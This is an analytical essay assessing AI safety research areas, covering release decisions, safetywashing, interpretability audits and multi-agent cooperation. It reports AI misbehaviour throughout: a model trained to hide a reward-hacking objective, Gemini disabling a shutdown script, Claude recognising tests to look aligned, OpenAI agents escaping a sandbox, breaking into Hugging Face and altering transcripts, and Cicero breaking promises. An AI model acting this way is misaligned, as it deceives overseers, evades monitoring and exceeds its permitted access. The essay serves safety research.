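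In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, turned hostile toward some users. Habryka said Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and he concluded that the alternatives to RLHF didn't produce a product a company could sell. But his account of the training relied on another commenter's guess, and others replied that Microsoft had done the alternative badly. Bing could also search the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it.

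Bing is better evidence about release decisions. Microsoft released a conspicuously unreliable chatbot because it wanted to compete in search, which is hard to explain if release decisions depend almost entirely on reliability. Similarly, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 despite some testers' doubts. Both cases fit Christiano's rule, or even the bottom row of the table.

Christiano also doubted that slower progress would have been much safer. He argued that if companies avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly, and that most useful safety work needs systems that are close to being dangerous. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing a simpler tax code so that people will hate taxes more. Critch later welcomed the quick release of GPT-4. Christiano also argued that a week's delay in 2018 would have helped little because people were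 doing so little to reduce the risk. That argument gets weaker as more people work on safety and governments start to act, so he could be right about RLHF in 2018 even if a similar speed-up could be harmful in 2026.

### Which kinds of safety come with capability

Speeding up release by a few weeks is worth it if the alignment work removes a serious danger, but not if it only makes answers more pleasant. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offered a way to distinguish these cases by checking whether the models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones.

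They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the model's position on the single scale along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

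| Safety test | A higher score means the model… | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers people should prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | answers very hard science questions | 78% |
| Chatbot Arena | wins more votes from users | 62% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists more attempts at misuse | −31% |
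| Sycophancy | repeats the user's opinion less | −67% |
| Weapons knowledge | knows less that would help an attacker | −81% to −88% |

About half of the safety tests mostly measured capability, including tests of how much people like a model's answers. This supports Critch's low opinion of preference learning as companies practiced it. A laboratory can improve its scores on these tests by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing."

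The bottom three rows fit Critch's rule less well. He treated reliability as one quantity that companies raise until customers are satisfied, but the models that pleased people more also tended to flatter them more and contain more knowledge about weapons. A company could therefore reach its required level on everything customers notice while the product became more dangerous to everyone else. Research on the qualities customers don't notice could make the released system safer without changing the release date, provided the company doesn't make those qualities a condition of release.

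The correlations don't show what any particular alignment technique did, because the models also differed in size, data and training. They also come only from models of 2024 or earlier. A high correlation isn't necessarily bad for safety. If better models avoid misconceptions automatically, that problem is on its way to being solved, and a researcher who wants to reduce risk should work on something else. Critch gave similar career advice in 2020, but this reasoning doesn't justify giving every kind of alignment or robustness work the same score.

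### The temptation of a partly aligned system

Under Critch's rule, the worst that safety research can do is waste some time. Krueger, his co-author on ARCHES, suggested in *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023) that it could do worse. He argued that nobody has a reason to release a badly aligned system, because it is of little use. A somewhat better system does many useful things but is still untrustworthy, and its developer has a huge incentive to release it. Krueger called this the "ditch of danger." His example was a developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 8,000 deaths, and almost all of that risk falls on people other than the developer.

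Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, made the same argument under the name "dangerous valley problem" and credited Krueger with helping them understand it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a release would earn the company $1 billion, while a disaster would cost it $50 billion, which is everything it has. The company gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 2%. Suppose the release is worth $5 billion to society, and the disaster would cost society $10 trillion. Society gains on average only if the chance is below 0.05%. If the chance is between those two figures, the company has a financial incentive to release a system that would, on average, leave society worse off.

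Now suppose safety researchers reduce the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%. The company now releases the system, so society's expected loss rises from zero to $100 billion. If they reduce the chance to 0.01% instead, the expected loss is only $1 billion and everyone benefits. Alignment research can therefore be harmful unless it reduces the risk far enough.

The argument holds only if the company would otherwise have delayed release. If it would have released the system at 5% anyway, the same partial success cuts the expected loss from $500 billion to $100 billion. Microsoft's decision about Bing suggests that some companies don't wait. Guest and colleagues thought it may even have been good that Microsoft had not used RLHF to cover up Bing's faults. In their view, the public learned about misalignment from a chatbot that did little harm, and a more polished product might have created a false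 sense of security.

They still considered alignment work extremely valuable. Their remedy for the valley was to change who decides whether a system is released, for example by requiring a license for risky systems, so that a regulator can refuse a release that suits only the developer. Critch's preference for accountability research makes more sense given this remedy. If a regulator insists on the 0.05% standard, technical progress that falls short of it can't lead to a harmful release.

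### Mythos, Fable and the release hold of 2026

Three decisions Anthropic made in 2026 show more directly what its releases depended on. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organizations that could use it to secure their software. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that before releasing anything like Mythos widely, it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try them on a less risky model.

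Less than three months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that some legitimate scientific and security work would be diverted too, and expected this to happen less often over time. It charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, so it had a strong commercial reason to find an acceptable way to release the model.

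This fits Critch's rule surprisingly well. The model was already good enough in other respects but lacked safeguards. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed the Fable models with safeguards in order to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. If the safeguards had taken until December, the public would probably have had to wait until then.

The shorter wait gave the selected organizations less time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Willison thought the extra time for them was a reasonable trade-off. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Critch's rule also leaves out a benefit of the safeguards, which let people use the model for ordinary work while limiting its use for attacks. The safeguards can do this while making the model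 only slightly less useful. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards.

Krueger's argument also applies, since better safeguards led Anthropic to reverse its decision against a general release. It is unclear whether the safeguards were good enough to get past the valley. The bypass that Amazon researchers found was minor, but six months without a disaster is weak evidence, because the valley can include disasters with a less than 1% chance of happening.

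By November Anthropic was delaying releases again. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The company had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring.

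The hold fits Critch's rule if the required level rises as models become more capable. Suppose the requirement in the earlier example starts at 5 and rises by half a point a month. Without the researchers' work, reliability still catches up in month 10, but their 4 extra points now bring release forward to month 2 instead of month 6. A rising requirement therefore makes the release date even more sensitive to safety research. It also gives that research a purpose it lacked in Critch's original example, because reliability that was enough for last year's model may be far too low for this year's.

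Critch expected customers to set the required level. Here Anthropic set it to protect outsiders, and could lower it if competitors got too far ahead. Investors' reaction gave the company little immediate reason to do so. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after Amodei announced, in the same essay, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. One day's share price is weak evidence about that decision, especially for a company that had gone public the same month.

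The training delay doesn't fully fit either rule. Anthropic set a minimum delay of six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Progress on alignment can't bring training forward during those six weeks, so all of it goes into making the model safer, as in the bottom row of the table. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. During an extension, faster progress on safety would mean an earlier start, as Critch would predict.

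*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that such choices also influence other companies. Job candidates tell rival firms that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, which makes those firms more interested in it. If this works, one company's safeguards lead others to require stronger ones, and the benefit is larger than either release rule implies. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Several safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

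That danger can arise without a public release, because a company can hold a model back from customers and still use it to develop the next one. Guest and colleagues had already noted that the dangerous valley can begin during training or limited use. Anthropic is trialing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop the next one, a much smaller concession than the hold on sales.

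Critch was roughly right about what decides the release date for the most dangerous abilities, at least at one cautious company. Christiano's rule better describes Bing and GPT-4o, where companies accepted faults in exchange for other things they wanted. Neither result justifies a helpfulness score as low as 1. When a company would otherwise hold back a powerful model, safeguards let people use it with less danger than an unprotected release would bring. Better alignment also improves the models that other companies would release anyway. The research is harmful mainly when it persuades a cautious company to release something that is still too dangerous, and nobody has shown that this usually happens.

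### How to tell the two rules apart

For each release, companies could publish the safety results they required, the results they got, and the release date they had planned before finishing the safety work. If most models only just pass and better safety methods mainly change the dates, Critch's rule is correct. If models increasingly pass by a wide margin while the dates stay about the same, the better methods are mostly reducing risk, as Christiano expected. The end of Anthropic's current hold will be a good time to check, because the company has already named the improvement it is waiting for.

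Researchers could make a better comparison using a cheap new safeguard that every company can copy. Some companies will adopt it before others, and researchers could check whether the early adopters released their next models sooner, or on schedule with fewer dangerous faults. They would have to compare companies with similar models and budgets, since richer companies may be both faster and safer.

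Release records can't show whether the lost time mattered, but the organizations with early access to Mythos could help answer that by reporting how many serious flaws they fixed each week before Fable came out. If they fixed most of them in the first month, the early release did defenders little harm. If they were still fixing flaws at the same rate in June, a later release would have been safer, and Critch's complaint about lost preparation time would deserve more weight than his critics gave it.

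## Interpretability: has looking inside models made them safer?

Critch gave interpretability a helpfulness score of 8 and forecast that its neglect score would fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030. But most of the growth was in a different kind of research from the one he had in mind. He favored Cynthia Rudin's strict sense of interpretability, and she co-wrote four of the seven papers he listed as good examples. One of them describes a model that predicts strokes from a short list of if-then rules. Critch was impressed by how little accuracy some models of this kind lost.

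AI companies went on to build very large language models without designing them to be interpretable. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team acknowledged some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but saw no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most capable systems. Most researchers instead tried to work out how finished models operate, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

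Critch's favorite use for interpretability, transparency between rival companies and countries, hasn't caught on either. The new methods have mainly helped developers examine their own systems.

### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. Like other neural networks, it consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the signals from earlier neurons by positive or negative weights and adds the results. The researchers looked for neurons that detected something recognizable, then examined the weights connecting them. One neuron detected cars by combining signals from earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responded most strongly when the windows were above the wheels. The researchers called a connected group of neurons like this a circuit.

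Many other neurons responded to several unrelated things. The most famous one responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The car signal also seemed to spread, in the next layer, into neurons that mostly detected dogs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so each neuron responds to several concepts.

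Suppose that a layer has two neurons and needs to represent cats, cars and poems. It could use these patterns, where the two numbers are the activity of the first and second neuron:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- poem: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither neuron stands for a single concept. The first neuron's activation rises for cats and falls for cars and poems. Later layers can still tell the patterns apart if the concepts rarely occur together. If all three occur at once, the patterns add up to (0, 0) and the network can't detect any of them. Superposition therefore works best for sparse concepts, which are absent from most inputs.

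### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few of them. In the example, a direction is one of the three patterns above. The autoencoder gives each direction d a strength f, which can't be negative, and uses them to rebuild the original activity x:

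x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training then minimizes

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second term penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few. λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the two neurons have activations of (2, 0). A cat strength of 2 reproduces this exactly. So does a cat strength of 3 with car and poem strengths of 1 each, because the extra signals cancel. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favors the simpler one. The loss is lowest at a cat strength of 1.95, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error. Real autoencoders also leave some error, and nobody knows how much of the model's important behavior depends on what they fail to reconstruct.

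Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. They infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it, then test their guess by turning the feature up or down.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, one of which became active when Claude processed a scam email. Claude normally refused to write such an email, but it wrote one when the researchers turned that feature up far enough. This is good evidence that some features affect what a model does.

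But the list of features was far from complete. Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a large sample of text, which means much of its capacity was wasted.

### Tracing a rhyme

Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to show how one active feature leads to another, which a list of features doesn't explain. Each graph is a diagram of how much each feature raises or lowers later features and the model's final answer. To draw one, the researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable copy trained to produce nearly the same results.

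Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one case, they asked the model to continue a line of verse that ended with "grab it". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and that they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Although the model writes one word or part of a word at a time, it did not improvise the line and find a rhyme only at the end.

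To check this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit." When they inserted a feature for "green," it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

This is convincing evidence of planning, which the researchers had not expected to find. But they said the graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding the graph for a few dozen words could take hours. A modern agent may write hundreds of thousands of words during a task.

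### Searching for a hidden objective

A safety auditor has a harder job than someone studying a poem, because the auditor may not know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a version of Claude about 52 supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during RLHF. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained Claude to exploit some of the flaws. It began to exploit others too, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

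Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three could inspect its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and adversarial prompts. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the objective.

The exercise shows that an audit can uncover a planted objective. This kind of objective is a real concern for researchers, since Højmark and colleagues later found o3 drifting toward its grader's preferences. The exercise is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, because the three successful teams had two advantages over the fourth and the training data contained documents about the flaws the model exploited. A real hidden objective might not come from documents that describe it so plainly.

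In a later experiment, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text, then had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model from beginning to end (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Agents with the tool did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

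### Google DeepMind's change of course

Optimism about sparse autoencoders suffered a setback in the same month as the hidden-objective study. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described using the autoencoders to recognize harmful requests. The simple alternative was a probe, which multiplies each number in a model's internal activity by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on requests labeled harmful or harmless.

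The team expected a probe built from a few readable features to perform better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests, such as new jailbreaks. It mostly performed worse, and the ordinary probe got nearly perfect results even on the unfamiliar requests. If a developer already knows what to look for and can collect examples, using an autoencoder seems to add work without improving accuracy.

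Google DeepMind later concluded that it had made tactical errors by spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team had measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It still considered them a powerful way to discover things nobody had thought to look for, including hidden goals and planning.

In April 2025, Amodei argued for more ambitious interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought AI systems as capable as a country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable for people not to understand how such systems work. He wanted a tool like a medical scan for AI, and said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

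Others were losing confidence in this vision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had still listed monitoring and auditing among the problems for the field to solve. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and helped found the field, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. He saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

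In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models in favor of "pragmatic" interpretability. The team now starts with a practical safety problem, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. It listed several reasons the older goal still seemed distant. Features can be spread over several layers as well as several neurons. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the disabled part was doing. Models now also use tools and write long chains of reasoning, which makes their behavior much harder to explain completely.

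Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behavior is to read its reasoning and test new instructions, without looking inside it. In one example from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction mattered more, although the behavior looked like self-protection. When they told the model that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

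The new approach had critics. One reader said that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would be useful. Another thought the failure of the old approach was foreseeable and the field had deferred too much to its founders. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers who have to beat simpler methods on every task will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

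Google DeepMind's team agreed that some researchers should keep pursuing basic science, but its argument was about where one more researcher would do the most good. The results with probes support that argument for known dangers such as harmful requests. They are less relevant to dangers nobody has thought of, because a probe needs examples to learn from.

### Were the networks tangled in the first place?

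Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit that inspired the idea of superposition, now thinks he and Olah misread it. He reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing later in the network uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly hid the car signal. He thinks the messy neurons in InceptionV1 came from problems with its architecture, and that weak research tools made them look worse.

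He tested this by training new versions of the network. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with no change to the network's size or training data. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together.

The results for language models are more surprising. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative signals separately, and his preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, is that about 90% of these signals have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. He thinks many apparently strange combinations developed step by step. For example, one neuron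 first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and finally the phrase "do it yourself."

If this holds up, researchers can study networks directly, without the approximation errors of a sparse autoencoder. It would also bring large models a little closer to the kind of interpretability that Critch preferred, although nobody designed them that way. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how he decides whether a neuron has one job or two. He also works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Even a perfect label for every neuron would be only a start, because a single decision can involve thousands of them.

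### Reasoning that a model does not write down

For a few years, developers could monitor their models more easily by reading the "chain of thought", the reasoning that modern models write out on hard problems before they answer. It often reveals a bad plan, but it is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

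That is one of the reasons Lindsey gave on 3 December 2026 for changing the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had long tried to explain the complete mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable parts. It now favors research that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behavior that a model doesn't mention and finding its cause. The two best-known industrial teams have now, a year apart, both moved away from complete explanation.

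Anthropic's most promising new tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their auditing experiment. It consists of two language models. The first turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original. A close match is impossible if the description leaves out everything important, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

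But the training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The first model could add a false detail without making the pattern much harder to rebuild. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a similar objection: the tool can generate the reasoning it is supposed to reveal, and nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to confirm the findings in their case studies.

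According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers also still use sparse autoencoders to find which features are active when a model does something worrying, and then watch for those features elsewhere. One difficulty is that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about things like grammar.

Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship program tried to fix this by averaging a model's activity over a whole message before applying the autoencoder. In one test, an AI model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a message 77% of the time. They were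 worse for picking out the right message from a group of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features, because averaging loses specific words.

Probes need little enough computation to run while a model works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time, which could help catch shortcuts that automatic checks miss. Developers would have to be careful about penalizing a model whenever the probe fires, since the model might learn to avoid the signal and keep cheating.

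Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Reliability is particularly hard to achieve when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every correct one. A second check can sort through the alarms, which is a good reason to use such a monitor alongside other methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

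### Better judgment by developers

Critch expected interpretability to stop developers from misjudging their own systems, and it has done best at this. The clearest case involved Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In Anthropic's usual tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

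Lindsey's team found a way to reduce this awareness. The general method is to record a model's internal activity on two prompts that differ mainly in one respect, here whether the situation seems to be a test. The difference between the two patterns gives a direction v. Researchers can then replace the model's activity x with

x − αv

where α controls the strength of the change. With less awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly about 8% of the time. The most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

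The 8% is a rough estimate. The true rate could be higher, because the change removed only part of the model's awareness, or lower, because changing a model's activity can have side effects that make it behave worse. Even so, accepting the original 0% would have badly misled Anthropic. Its researchers later used natural language autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

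Developers learned more about their models in these cases, but the cases don't show how much safer the models became. Finding out that a test is invalid doesn't remove the bad behavior, and Anthropic released both models. Crediting interpretability with a large reduction in risk would require an example in which a developer found a dangerous fault by looking inside a model, could not have found it another way, and then fixed it or canceled the release.

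### Accountability to outsiders

Critch's second hope was that outsiders could use interpretability to hold companies to account. An incident in July 2026 gave them a good reason to try. AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test in restricted environments. They escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for a way to cheat on the test.

The nonprofit evaluator METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mainly from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The transcripts were risky evidence because the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

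Henry did not find the words "activation," "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51. The investigators could not even query the main model, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either. Immature tools were also a problem. Google DeepMind's team had warned seven months earlier that most interpretability techniques struggle with large models that act as agents in complicated environments.

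A simpler tool than interpretability might have been enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand, but it wasn't running at the time. The case for interpretability is stronger for future models that write down less of their reasoning or falsify more of it.

Anthropic uses interpretability to investigate misbehavior by its own models, including attacks on real computer systems, and publishes some of what it finds. This gives the public better explanations, but the company being held to account still decides what to examine. Outsiders have more freedom with models that anyone can download. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their tool for several of these models, so a university or regulator could use the tool without permission, though not on the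 most capable models.

### Trust between rivals

The mutual transparency that Critch hoped would support treaties has hardly begun to appear. Companies and governments could have used it in 2026, when they were discussing a coordinated slowdown, but they turned to methods other than interpretability.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. A rival can learn a lot from these steps, and none of the three measurements requires understanding a neural network.

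Commercial and military secrecy is part of the obstacle. Letting a competitor examine a model's internals could give away the model, and a company could show inspectors a different model from the one it uses. A treaty would therefore need tests that everyone trusts, and secure ways to identify a model and run those tests on it. Better interpretability could provide only the tests. Critch described the theoretical benefits of mutual transparency well, but he underestimated how much else would have to be in place first.

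Of the three benefits Critch gave as reasons for an 8, one has been strong, one weak and one almost absent, so a 5 or 6 seems fairer so far. The benefit to developers could grow quickly if models' written reasoning becomes useless for monitoring, because there may then be few other ways to notice that a model is hiding something.

### Is interpretability still neglected?

Critch was clearly right that interpretability would attract much more work. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers working on reverse engineering alone.

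His explanation for the growth has proved less accurate. He expected many companies to invest in interpretability to speed up development, because it would be a "crucial bottleneck" for their products. Instead, companies made their models far more capable while understanding very little of what happened inside them. Much of the early investment came from people worried about safety, many of them at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Commercial demand is growing now that companies such as Goodfire sell interpretability tools, but it didn't drive the early advances.

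Interpretability has progressed since 2020, though unevenly. Researchers then struggled to interpret the last layer of an image classifier. They can now find a rhyme that a language model has planned, reduce the model's awareness of being tested and translate parts of its internal activity into rough English. The methods are still improving. A technique called the Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) reported a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

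These advances might lower the neglect score from 6 to about 4, measured against the need Critch described in 2020. That is a large drop compared with most of the other areas, so the forecast looks right in direction and rough size. For the score to reach 2 by 2030, outsiders would also have to be able to use the methods. The need is also greater than Critch assumed, because models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down.

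### What would change the score

Researchers could separate the value of interpretability from that of other evidence by repeating the hidden-objective exercise with groups given access to the model's internals, its training data, both or neither. Each group should include several teams, and the hidden objectives should vary. If teams with the internals found many objectives that the others missed, interpretability would deserve much of the credit it now shares with data searches. Companies could run the same comparison on real models before release and publish which faults they found only by examining the internals.

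Amodei's goal is to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, an early deadline. Anthropic would meet it convincingly if outside auditors planted a wide range of faults in a current model and the company's tools found most of them with few false alarms.

The next serious incident will help show whether interpretability improves accountability, Critch's second benefit. OpenAI or another company could keep the model involved, save a record of its internal activity and let independent investigators study both. If they found something that wasn't in the written transcripts, that would be some evidence for the benefit. Evidence for his third benefit would require two rival companies or governments to agree on a test of each other's models, carry it out and then accept a limit they would otherwise have refused.

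## Multi-agent learning: did cooperation research keep up with AI agents?

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a helpfulness score of 2 and forecast that its neglect score would fall from 4 in 2020 to 0 in 2030. He expected the field to keep growing because agents that train against one another always have more to learn as their opponents improve. But he doubted that the field would become "civic-minded" unless arguments like his changed how its researchers thought.

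The fleets of machines that Critch expected now exist. By November 2026, Anthropic was running a team of 1,000 agents on one problem. Critch had a low opinion of multi-agent learning, but he partly exempted research on cooperation between separately trained agents. That research has grown much more slowly than the fleets have.

### Cooperation becomes a field

Less than a month after Critch's post, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed making cooperation its own research field. The researchers, most of whom worked at DeepMind, defined cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Agents would have to understand one another's aims, communicate despite mistrust, make promises that others can rely on, and build institutions such as norms and legal systems. For example, a self-driving car might make room for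 another only if the second car can credibly promise to cross the lane rather than stay in it.

Dafoe and colleagues shared Critch's worry that agents could use cooperative skills to collude and exclude others. Some of these skills could also help agents coerce others, since an agent that can make a believable promise can probably make a believable threat.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, started in 2021 with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a philanthropic organization. That year DeepMind released Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 test scenarios that put trained agents among unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot was close to Critch's exception. Agents from rival companies will interact without having trained together, so an agent that cooperates only with its training partners isn't much use.

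The most impressive result came in November 2022 from Meta's Cicero, which played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Cicero combined a language model with a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Over 40 online games, its average score was more than twice that of its human opponents. But Diplomacy players also gain by betraying an ally at the right moment. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, yet other researchers later found games in which it broke its promises.

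ChatGPT came out eight days after Meta announced Cicero, and developers soon stopped building most agents this way. They now usually give a language model instructions, tools and a memory, and make a team by running many copies. The copies can exchange messages immediately, without having trained together. Companies therefore built fleets of agents largely without the research Critch expected them to use, and the agents interacted according to whatever tendencies the model already had.

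### Five agents and a lake

To find out what those habits were, Piatti, Jin and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024), with some funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Five copies of a language model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then sees the others' catches and can discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than five tons are left, the lake never recovers. The group succeeds if the lake lasts for 12 months.

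If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x tons in total, it holds 2(h − x) tons the next month, or 100 if that is smaller. The stock doesn't shrink as long as

2(h − x) ≥ h, so x ≤ h / 2

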